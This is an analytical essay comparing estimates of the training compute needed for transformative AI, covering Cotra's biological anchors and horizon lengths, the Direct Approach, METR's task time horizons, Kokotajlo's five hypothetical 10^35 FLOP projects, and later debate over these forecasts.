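The problem with her long-horizon anchor is instead the time that training would take. It needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points that each last about a year, and eight billion copies of the model running at human speed would take 80,000 years to gather them. Cotra expected developers would have to run the model at thousands of forward passes per second to finish in a reasonable time. Running it faster shortens training without changing the number of operations, so this objection affects whether the run is feasible but not the estimate of 10^38 FLOP.

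### How much of the spread comes from size

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so each order of magnitude in size adds two orders of magnitude in compute. The Direct Approach's 4.1 × 10^15 parameters are 1.1 orders of magnitude more than Cotra's 3 × 10^14, which accounts for 2.3 orders of magnitude in compute.

Cotra's network takes 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter, four orders of magnitude less than the Direct Approach's central case. The Direct Approach's larger model accounts for a little over half of that gap, and its much higher ratio of 1,150 tokens per parameter accounts for the remaining 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the Direct Approach also used 20 tokens per parameter with the same compute, its model would have 3 × 10^16 parameters and size would account for the whole gap. Under the 2024 refit, the larger model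 adds 1.7 orders of magnitude and the lower ratio of 11 tokens per parameter subtracts 0.3, leaving a gap of 1.4.

Among Cotra's own anchors, differences in model size affect only the genome anchor. The short-, medium- and long-horizon networks all have 3 × 10^14 parameters, so none of the seven orders of magnitude between their medians comes from size. The genome anchor's model is 5.6 orders of magnitude smaller but runs at the same speed, so the square rule doesn't apply. Only the amount of data shrinks, which lowers the compute by 0.8 × 5.6, or about 4.5 orders of magnitude, and the model's longer horizon adds back 0.7. The lifetime and evolution anchors, which mark the two ends of her range, don't specify a model size.

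## Comparing task length with text length

Cotra's short- and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude because they assume different effective horizon lengths, the H in her training formula. The Direct Approach also uses a length, the roughly 21,000 tokens a model must write before a judge can recognise its work. Both lengths represent how long an AI has to stay competent, and both depend mostly on judgement. But they measure different things and affect the compute requirement very differently.

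### What the two lengths measure

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a change to the model helped. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post from the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario), quotes Cotra's list of things that make the horizon longer. Feedback may be rare, or a noisy substitute for what the developer wants. An action's consequences may take a long time to appear or depend on luck, and some very important situations may hardly ever come up.

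The horizon can therefore be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra gives the example of a model that answers customer service calls. Its horizon could be as long as a call, but she expects it to be much shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

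In the Direct Approach, length (k-performance) describes a finished model's output, regardless of how the model was trained. Next-token prediction has almost the shortest possible horizon, since feedback arrives at every token, but a model trained only that way could in principle write 21,000 convincing tokens.

### Putting them in the same units

The text lengths in the Direct Approach convert to the following times at Cotra's reading speed of four words a second and a typing speed of one word a second.

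| Text | Tokens | Time to read | Time to type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th percentile of Epoch AI's poll | 3,129 | 10 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Average scientific paper | 5,600 | 18 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Central case | 21,000 | 66 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 85th percentile of the poll | 141,714 | 7.4 hours | 30 hours |

Cotra's medium band, to which she gave the most weight, runs from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks. It contains every time in the table except the ten minutes needed to read the shortest text, so the two methods seem to give consistent estimates of how long an AI must stay competent.

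The agreement depends on which activity we time. Composing a scientific paper takes longer than typing it, and the research behind it can take months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which falls in Cotra's long band.

### The cost of a tenfold increase

In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times longer takes ten times the compute. The Direct Approach is far more sensitive to its length, because text ten times longer requires a tenth of the divergence from human text. At the cheapest split between model size and data, A/N^α and B/D^β stay in a fixed ratio, so both must fall tenfold. To achieve this, N has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/α) and D by 10^(1/β). Since C = 6ND, compute rises by

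10^(1/α + 1/β).

| Constants | Increase in model size | Increase in data | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 870 times | 3,700 times | 10^6.5, or 3.3 million times |
| 2024 refit | 750 times | 540 times | 10^5.6, or 400,000 times |

Even doubling the text length takes 91 times the compute with the printed constants and 49 times with the refit. The judge gains evidence with each token, so the model has to be more accurate at every token to go unrecognised for longer. Under the scaling law, each further gain in accuracy takes much more compute than the last. A longer horizon increases the compute needed for each piece of feedback but doesn't require a more accurate model.

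The gap becomes enormous for long tasks. A person reading nonstop would get through about 170 million tokens in a year. Requiring a model to pass as human over that much text would raise the Direct Approach's central estimate from 10^35 to about 10^60 FLOP, or to 10^54 with the refit. Lengthening Cotra's horizon from 66 minutes to a year would multiply her estimate by only 8,000.

### How the input ranges become a spread

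The 15th and 85th percentiles for text length differ by a factor of 45, or 1.66 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the 1.66 by 6.5 gives a spread of 10.8 orders of magnitude in compute. With the slowdown factor held at 53, the estimates run from about 5 × 10^29 to 3 × 10^40 FLOP. With the refit, they run from 6 × 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP, a narrower spread of 9.3 orders of magnitude.

Cotra's full range of horizons runs from one second to a billion seconds, nine orders of magnitude in length and therefore nine in compute. The range for text length covers only the middle 70% of the probability, so the comparable figure for Cotra is her middle 70%. Under her weights for the three horizon anchors, that runs from about 30 seconds to 130 days, or 5.6 orders of magnitude. Her range of lengths is still thousands of times wider than Barnett and Besiroglu's, but it produces little more than half the spread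 in compute.

Narrowing the Direct Approach's range would be especially valuable. Halving the uncertainty about text length, measured in orders of magnitude, would remove about five orders of magnitude from the spread.

### Why training might need long horizons

Cotra's case for long horizons rests on her view that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She thought a model could make the economy grow ten times faster within a few years in two main ways, either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by greatly speeding up the research behind some other transformative technology. Either way, it would face problems that its training data didn't cover.

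She doubted that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, could provide this ability directly. It applies the same simple update to every data point, whereas a person can reason about what a particular experience implies. Researchers had used the method for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she expected meta-learning to be necessary.

She also drew on how animals learn when she set her default horizon for meta-learning at the length of an animal generation. Dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and she thought natural selection had probably improved such abilities over hundreds of millions of generations.

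This analogy is limited because natural selection gets most of its information from which animals leave descendants, while a developer can measure a model's errors at every step. Cotra herself called the generation length a naive default. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* gives more than even odds that the number of feedback loops should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but disputes the large extra multiplier for horizon length.

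She also described what long-horizon training might look like. Copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. Alternatively, a model could spend subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra gave at least as much space to the reasons developers might avoid such training. A model can imitate experts, whose behaviour already reflects long experience. People can also reward actions they expect to have good results later. If predicting those rewards is much easier than acting well, a small amount of human feedback could train a small reward model, which could then score a large model's actions many times.

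A long problem can also be divided into short steps. People reach a big decision, such as whether to sell a company, through a series of smaller judgements that they can explain. Developers could train a model on the smaller judgements, have it combine thousands of them, and then train it to produce the final answer directly. Cotra noted that DeepMind had used essentially this method for its Go programs.

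Skills might also transfer from short tasks to long ones. A model that learns to add numbers of up to N digits may find the general rule, which works for much longer numbers. Or the long-term part of a task may be easy to learn. In one of her examples, a simulated creature must work out how to control a complicated body and then discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. The second lesson has a very long horizon, but it is so simple that the creature needs few examples.

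Some work also naturally comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist spends days assessing one company and then moves on to the next, and parts of law and medicine are similar. Cotra thought these approaches would take time to develop, so she found it more plausible that they would reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Mixing short and long horizons

A real training run would probably teach skills with different horizons, so H in the formula is an average. Cotra modelled this with a series of horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, until the longest horizon gets all the data that is left.

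For q = 0.2, the average horizon is

0.2 × (1 + 8 + 8² + ... + 8^8) + 8^9 ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 seconds,

or 4.4 years. The 8 appears because each step multiplies the horizon by 10 and the remaining share of the data by 0.8. For q = 0.8, the multiplier is 2 and the average is about 920 seconds, or 15 minutes. An intermediate value of 0.5 gives 25 days.

| Share at each step (q) | Average horizon | Compute, scaled from the medium-horizon median |
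|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 1.3 × 10^38 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 2 × 10^36 FLOP |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 9 × 10^32 FLOP |

The longest tasks dominate the average even when they are extremely rare. With q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million lasts a billion seconds, but those points account for more than half of the 15-minute average. The estimate therefore depends on whether a transformative model needs any training of that length, and Cotra had no measurement of q to settle this.

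### A third length, measured by METR

When Cotra wrote, GPT-3 could do few tasks that would take a person more than a minute of thought. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since measured how that limit has moved. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took skilled people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they then fitted the curve

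probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person takes and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The constant h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months across the models in between.

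The trend continued and sped up with later models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

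That pace is about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had found the same rate in METR's earlier data and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An AI usually finishes them several times faster. The compute estimates instead use the amount of experience the model needed for each piece of feedback in training, or the length of a text. A long text may be easy to write. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers write fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play, whereas a short program may take days.

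The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in task length also aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

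### Task length has grown faster than the Direct Approach implies

METR's data allow a rough check on how much training compute long tasks require. GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP to train, and the largest training run at the start of 2025 took about 5 × 10^25. If o3 used as much as that run, compute rose 50,000-fold from GPT-2 to o3, while the time horizon rose 3,300-fold. Each tenfold increase in task length then required about 22 times as much physical compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, it required about 140 times as much effective compute.

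Both figures are closer to the 10 in Cotra's formula than to the 400,000 or more in the Direct Approach. Under the Direct Approach, the same growth in effective compute should have made convincing text only 15 to 22 times longer. The check compares just two models, and developers changed their training methods between them, so it can't give a reliable exponent. But it shows that AI can become capable of much longer tasks without a matching fall in loss.

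One reason is that a worker who notices and fixes mistakes can do a task ten times longer without having to make mistakes a tenth as often. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, while OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. The tests also check only whether the final result works, whereas the judge in the Direct Approach counts every detectable difference from human writing, including harmless ones. This is a further reason to treat 10^35 FLOP as an upper bound.

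### What the long tasks imply about training horizons

AI Futures Project guessed that training in 2025 was perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Even if the last 1% had a horizon of a 40-hour week, the average horizon would be only about 24 minutes, near the bottom of Cotra's medium band. Models with roughly this kind of training now complete week-long tasks, which supports her arguments for short horizons. The methods also worked years before she expected.

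An experiment on smaller problems directly supports two of those arguments. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents became harder to train as tasks required more steps, because they had more chances to go wrong and it was harder to identify the decisions that mattered. Bundling several steps into one action or setting subgoals made training more stable. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training.

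The evidence is much weaker for work that a program can't check. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

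AI's horizons are also shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while a company's projects usually depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

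Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real software problems from METR's own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted, so a time horizon describes something like the work of a capable newcomer. This matters for Cotra's argument about learning on the job, because the tests don't show whether a model could spend months in a job and become as effective as the maintainers.

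If that ability needs training with feedback that comes only after a year, even a small amount of it would raise the estimate. If 1% of the data points were a year long, the average horizon would be at least 3.7 days. Scaling Cotra's medium-horizon median to that horizon gives about 3 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If 10% were a year long, the result would be about 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

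## Asking what 10^35 FLOP could build

Cotra began with a model about as large as a brain and calculated how much compute it would take to train. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher then studying AI forecasts, instead fixed the compute budget at 10^35 FLOP and asked what researchers could build with it.

He imagined that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so DeepMind could use 10^35 to train its successor, and a routine experiment would use 10^32 instead of 10^20. He then asked how likely it was that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020. He intended the answer as an estimate of the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough with 2020 algorithms.

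He later wrote that a millionfold increase would have made much the same point, but he chose a larger one to make the post look less like a set of ideas for building powerful AI soon. The resulting budget is close to Cotra's median. In a footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he says he measured her published curve with a ruler and found 45% to 55% of the probability below 10^35. That agrees with the combined median of 1 × 10^35 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP rebuilt earlier.

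Starting with a fixed compute budget can reveal options that the usual method misses. The usual method asks how much compute a particular design would take to train. As one reviewer of the post pointed out, this assumes that the design is a sensible use of the compute. Researchers might get the same result more easily some other way with the same budget.

### Five ways to spend it

**OmegaStar** is a game-playing model ten million times larger than AlphaStar. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. OmegaStar would have 10^15, about the number of synapses in a human brain. AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP to train, so giving OmegaStar the same amount of practice would take 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. Kokotajlo would train it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store at once, so that it didn't forget one while learning another. He put the total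 at 10^34 FLOP, but his own figures give 30,000 × 10^30 = 3 × 10^34, about a third of the budget. The rest would go to predicting text, images and video, and to conversations with billions of people.

A shortage of data is less likely here, because games produce new experience for as long as the model plays. Kokotajlo hoped such varied practice would produce general skills that transfer between games. However, some people he consulted worried that very large models of this kind might learn worse than small ones, and skill at games might not transfer to ordinary work.

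**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 tokens of text, audio and video. The public would write a library of prompts for it, each performing a small job such as splitting a vague question into precise ones or judging which of several plans is best. Other prompts would combine these jobs into larger routines, such as checking facts by extracting the claims from a text, searching the web for each and comparing the results. Enough of these routines would form what Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy, which could make plans, carry them out and leave itself notes for later. He would run 50,000 bureaucracies, copy the most successful with variations, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

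**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, would evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, so with 10^35 FLOP the project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, which he thought might save one or two orders of magnitude. The programmers could also let animals pass on what they had learned, make large brains need little food, and add machines that feed creatures for solving puzzles. He compared this with dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than natural selection does. But he did not estimate how much these other changes would save, and they would have to supply the remaining four or five orders of magnitude.

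The budget does allow a large breeding programme. One human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, so 10^35 FLOP would cover 100 billion such lifetimes. Kokotajlo later suggested that the project would work if breeders could turn chimpanzees into a species as intelligent as people using fewer than a trillion animals. A trillion would fit the budget only if simulating a chimpanzee's life took at most a tenth as much compute as simulating a human's.

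**Skunkworks** would automate engineering. NASA had already flown antennas designed by a program that repeatedly altered a design, simulated it and kept the best versions. Two evolved antennas together reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventional ones. Kokotajlo would make each simulation a million times more detailed and test 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations, which uses all twelve orders of magnitude. He wasn't sure the result would be transformative, though he thought it might help design molecular machines or weapons. An aerospace engineer replied that his own simulations were limited more by a lack of experimental data than by computing power. For example, engineers have few good measurements of how fuel sloshes in zero gravity. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine the proposal.

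**Neuromorph** would simulate a scanned human brain, filling in whatever the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details. Each neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s to simulate, so a whole brain takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Kokotajlo allowed 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year, during which the brain might learn something, as a baby's does. Simulating 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations brings the total to 10^35 FLOP. He thought this was the least likely of the five to succeed, but still gave it better than even odds.

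### Checking the budget for Amp(GPT-7)

By the rule C = 6ND, training GPT-7 takes

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP,

six times the 10^34 that Kokotajlo allowed. For the bureaucracies, he assumed 100 million calls to the model in each run:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 6 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP.

A commenter noticed that this estimate counts six operations per parameter, although running a model takes only two. The corrected figure is 5 × 10^34 FLOP, which brings the whole project to 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, almost exactly the budget.

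The same commenter found a larger error in the other direction. The calculation allows only one token per call, too few to split up a question or check a claim. At 500 tokens per call, the search would take 2.5 × 10^37 FLOP, 250 times the budget. The 4 × 10^34 FLOP left after training would be enough for about 2,000 bureaucracies over 2,000 generations, which is still a large search.

The training data is also a problem. GPT-7 would need 10^17 tokens, about 330 times Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text, so nearly all of its data would have to come from audio and video. Kokotajlo expected GPT-7's loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, that would be impossible, because GPT-3's loss would be about 2.0 nats and no model can go below 1.69.

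However, GPT-7's reducible loss would be very small, at 0.0078 nats with the constants printed in 2022 and 0.0019 with the 2024 refit. By the Direct Approach's formula, its text would pass as human for about 12,000 tokens with the 2022 constants and 50,000 with the refit. The Direct Approach requires 21,000, so whether the language model alone would be good enough depends on which constants are right.

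### Moving probability down from the upper anchors

Kokotajlo thought all five projects would probably produce something transformative, perhaps at once. Based on his own reasoning, he estimated a 99% probability that at least one would succeed, then lowered it to 90% to allow for unknown problems and other people's opinions.

Anyone who thinks 10^35 FLOP has an 80% chance of being enough has to change the weights in Cotra's distribution, because they can leave only 20% of the probability above that level. Under the bell-curve approximation used earlier, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, her long-horizon and evolution anchors and the 10% she placed above all the anchors together contribute about 31%. These three must therefore get less weight, even if the lower anchors put no probability above 10^35 FLOP.

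To raise the probability below 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80%, Kokotajlo proposed multiplying the probability of every amount below that point by 1.6 and of every amount above it by 0.4. The new median is the amount that was at Cotra's 31st percentile, since 0.5/1.6 ≈ 0.31. Applying this rescaling to the approximate mixture gives the following medians.

| Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough | New median (FLOP) |
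|---|---|
| 50% | 10^35 |
| 65% | 3 × 10^33 |
| 80% | 2 × 10^32 |
| 90% | 7 × 10^31 |

Moving from 50% to 80% therefore lowers the median by almost three orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo considered this a conservative estimate, because the method makes the curve drop suddenly at 10^35, to a quarter of its height in the 80% case. A smooth curve would start falling before that point, so more of the probability would lie at lower values.

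A reader objected that the stories give no reason to move probability to values so far below 10^35. The reader argued that someone who had doubted existing methods could ever work, but was convinced by the five projects, might reasonably put the new probability close to 10^35. Kokotajlo answered that a person who rules out high values should spread the probability over all the remaining values. He also argued that being confident in 10^35 while strongly doubting 10^29 would require an implausible ability to tell two outlandish scenarios apart. He thought someone who assigns 80% by 10^35 should assign roughly 40% by 10^29. Scaling up the approximate mixture gives only about 22%, so his higher figure needs separate evidence about smaller training runs.

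### Replies from Carlsmith, Shah and Cotra

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on the brain's computing speed, gave a 65% probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough to build AI capable of planning and of understanding its own situation, and 25% for 10^29 FLOP. The 65% included a 35% chance that scaling up and fine-tuning models trained on short tasks would be enough. If that failed, he gave OmegaStar and similar training a 40% chance, which added 26 points, and all other approaches added 4. He suspected that some of the argument's force came from how impressive a trillion sounds, and wondered whether the same exercise would have misled people in earlier decades. Kokotajlo replied that he had written out the examples because a trillion meant nothing to him, and that earlier forecasters had no scaling trends to extrapolate.

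Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested Neuromorph on a much smaller animal, the worm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, so simulating 100 worms for a day in each of 100 generations would take only 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about $3 of computing. Shah asked why nobody had made a convincing worm if the method works for people. Kokotajlo suggested that a worm's genes may specify each neuron individually, which they couldn't do for a human brain, and that researchers had been trying to copy the worm faithfully when any competent behaviour would have been enough. Shah wasn't persuaded, because even a worm a hundred times harder to simulate would cost only $300. He also expected a brain project to run into many unanswered questions, such as how to connect the neurons and feed in information, and searching through the possible answers could use up the budget.

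After these discussions, Kokotajlo lowered his answer from 90% to 80%. He attributed about 5 of the 20 points of doubt to the chance that the scaling laws break down and the other projects fail too. He attributed another 10 to the possibility that long tasks need long training horizons whatever the method, and 5 to unknown problems, including a shortage of data.

Cotra disagreed with Kokotajlo mostly about horizons. In an exchange before the post, she said that someone who thought a larger GPT would be transformative should put most of the weight on her short-horizon anchor. By 2023 she largely agreed with him. *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, records her agreement that language models trained on short tasks, plus some tinkering, were the most likely route. She counted him among the few people whose 2020 views on this had been more accurate than hers.

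Kokotajlo's example in that debate was 100 trillion short data points and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If the short data points last a second each, the average horizon is only two seconds, because only one data point in a million is long. Scaling Cotra's short-horizon median from 32 seconds to two gives 6 × 10^29 FLOP. Cotra still expected to need a larger model and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, because language models weren't good at learning from examples in a prompt and were easy to trick. Kokotajlo admitted he had underestimated how long it takes to make products work, but he thought this would delay AI by a few years without greatly raising the compute requirement.

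### Do five stories make 90%?

The reviewer who liked the reversed question was less impressed by the examples, because they describe what goes into each project but not what it would produce. GPT-3's training compute would have been enough for a smaller version of the Amp search, with 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 100,000 one-token calls per run. The reviewer asked why nobody had tried this. Unless someone can say what the smaller search would achieve, it's hard to know whether the large one would be enough.

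Each story also depends on several things going right. For Amp(GPT-7), the scaling trend has to continue, the data has to exist, the bureaucracies have to work together without accumulating mistakes, and some test has to pick out the useful bureaucracies. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met given the ones before it, the project has a 41% chance of success.

Five projects make up for this only if they can fail independently. If they were fully independent and each had even odds, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. But suppose they all depend on a premise with a 70% chance of being true, such as that enormous searches can find intelligence without some further insight. If each project still has even odds when the premise holds, the chance of at least one success falls to 68%. Carlsmith thought Neuromorph would succeed in almost exactly the cases where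 ordinary neural networks did, so it adds little to the total. Kokotajlo considered Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph less exposed to a failure of the scaling laws, so he gave that risk only 5 points.

The five-year period creates a different difficulty, because methods could improve during it. Researchers would need time to learn how to use the machines, collect data and fix failed runs, and Carlsmith noted that "2020 techniques" could mean either no new breakthroughs or none of this everyday work. They would also have a trillion times more compute for experiments. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, suggested using it to search for better learning algorithms, which could make their methods far better than those of the real 2020. Many laboratories would also be trying at once. A high probability of success in Kokotajlo's scenario therefore doesn't directly give the probability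 that a single run of 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the algorithms that existed in 2020.

### Using the question as a check

The question is still useful for finding inconsistencies. A reader can estimate the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough with 2020 algorithms, then compare it with what the other methods imply. The Direct Approach uses a 2022 baseline, so the equivalent amount is 4 × 10^34 FLOP at the slow rate of algorithmic progress used earlier and 1.1 × 10^34 FLOP at the fast rate.

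| Estimate | Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| Cotra's mixture | 49% |
| Direct Approach, upper bound, 2022 constants | 44–47% |
| Direct Approach, upper bound, 2024 refit | 60–64% |
| Direct Approach, reduced for imitation, 2022 constants | 65–69% |
| Direct Approach, reduced for imitation, 2024 refit | 81–84% |
| Barnett's best guess | 70–79% |
| Carlsmith | 65% |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 90%, later 80% |

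The first six rows assume bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The Direct Approach rows include only the uncertainty from Epoch AI's two polls and leave out the adjustment for past training runs, which would lower the probabilities by several points. The upper-bound rows give minimum probabilities.

Someone who accepts the refitted scaling law and Epoch AI's reduction for imitation should therefore give an answer near 80%. If they still answer 50% after considering the five projects, they should reconsider either the reduction or their doubts about the projects. Kokotajlo recommended asking the same question about 10^29 FLOP when people already agree about 10^35. When they all think 10^35 is too little, he suggested 10^41, which would be enough to simulate evolution without shortcuts.

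### What developers built

Amp(GPT-7) is the closest of the five to later AI systems. Developers now build agents from language models that divide up a task, search the web, write programs and check the results, as Amp(GPT-7)'s bureaucracies would have done. But they improve these agents mostly by reinforcement learning on successful attempts, instead of breeding thousands of competing bureaucracies. Reasoning models also combine prediction and practice, as OmegaStar would have done, but their developers start with text and then add practice, mainly in mathematics and coding.

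These systems took far less compute than Kokotajlo imagined. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, one two-billionth of his 10^35. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^28 FLOP, still seven orders of magnitude below his figure. The systems became useful at this scale without transforming the economy, so they support his choice of design more strongly than his estimate of how much compute would be enough.

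## Weighing biological analogy against extrapolated trends

Kokotajlo's projects and the other estimates all draw on what brains can do or on how AI models have improved so far. These two kinds of evidence mislead in different ways, and the AI systems of 2026 offer a partial test of both.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The brain is proof that general intelligence is possible with a modest amount of compute. Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, about a quarter of an H100 chip's peak speed. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 32, less than twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

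A newborn's brain already has a design that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Cotra's lifetime anchor leaves out most of that evolutionary search, while her evolution anchor counts all of it. Developers have to do some of the search themselves, and biology doesn't show how much. The two anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so the human brain gives only a very rough scale for the compute needed. Narrowing that range requires a conversion from brains to machines, and Cotra had to choose hers largely by judgement.

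Extrapolation needs no such conversion because all its measurements come from machines, but it does need a way to relate loss to ability, and it only works if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Larger training runs also do more to limit errors in extrapolated trends than errors in biological analogies. If the brain computes ten times faster than Carlsmith's median estimate, Cotra's three horizon anchors are each about 60 times too low, and larger runs won't directly expose the mistake. An error in a scaling law's slope, however, matters less when the law is extrapolated over a shorter distance. The Direct Approach's corrected central case, 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP, is 8.7 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla. A law fitted to runs of up to 10^27 FLOP would have to be extrapolated only 5.4 orders of magnitude.

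### The dispute over biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, attacked the biological evidence in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He agreed that brains show human-level AI to be possible, and thought it safe to predict that someone would build it eventually. He thought the date was much harder to predict. People foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone gets the date of such an invention right until about two years beforehand, and often not even then.

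His main argument was that machines and brains use resources in different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought a count of the brain's operations was just as uninformative unless the forecaster could connect evolution's search for intelligence with human researchers' search for it.

He also doubted that anyone would ever do the training run whose compute Cotra had estimated. If AI arrived around 2040, he expected it to come from a method nobody yet knew. If it arrived around 2025, he thought a known method must have worked with far less compute than she thought likely.

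Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had treated a bound as a prediction. He reads Cotra's report as estimating when even existing methods would be enough to build transformative AI, without assuming that it will be built that way. On this reading, a better method would only bring the date forward.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his essay. He argued that the bound holds only if the brute-force project would work, and that human ignorance might raise the compute needed by much more than the single order of magnitude Cotra allowed for machine inefficiency. The estimate could grow again, he argued, because it had already grown from one brain's computation in earlier forecasts to about ten trillion times as much in hers.

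Karnofsky is right that better methods can only lower the compute requirement, but only the evolution anchor comes close to being an upper bound, because it alone counts the whole search that produced intelligence. The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, depends on guesses about how neural networks learn from long experience. Cotra's combined median is near that figure and is better read as a best guess than as an upper bound.

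Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute between Cotra and Yudkowsky for Astral Codex Ten in 2022, calling Cotra's method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky offered few numbers, but he had, not entirely seriously, given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

### Which inputs held up

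Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Crox used Epoch AI's data, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's forecast.

Cotra and Davidson came close on the growth in AI spending and the fall in the price of computation, but they left out a third source of growth, longer training runs. Their worst error was on algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be about 1.3-fold a year when it was actually about 3-fold.

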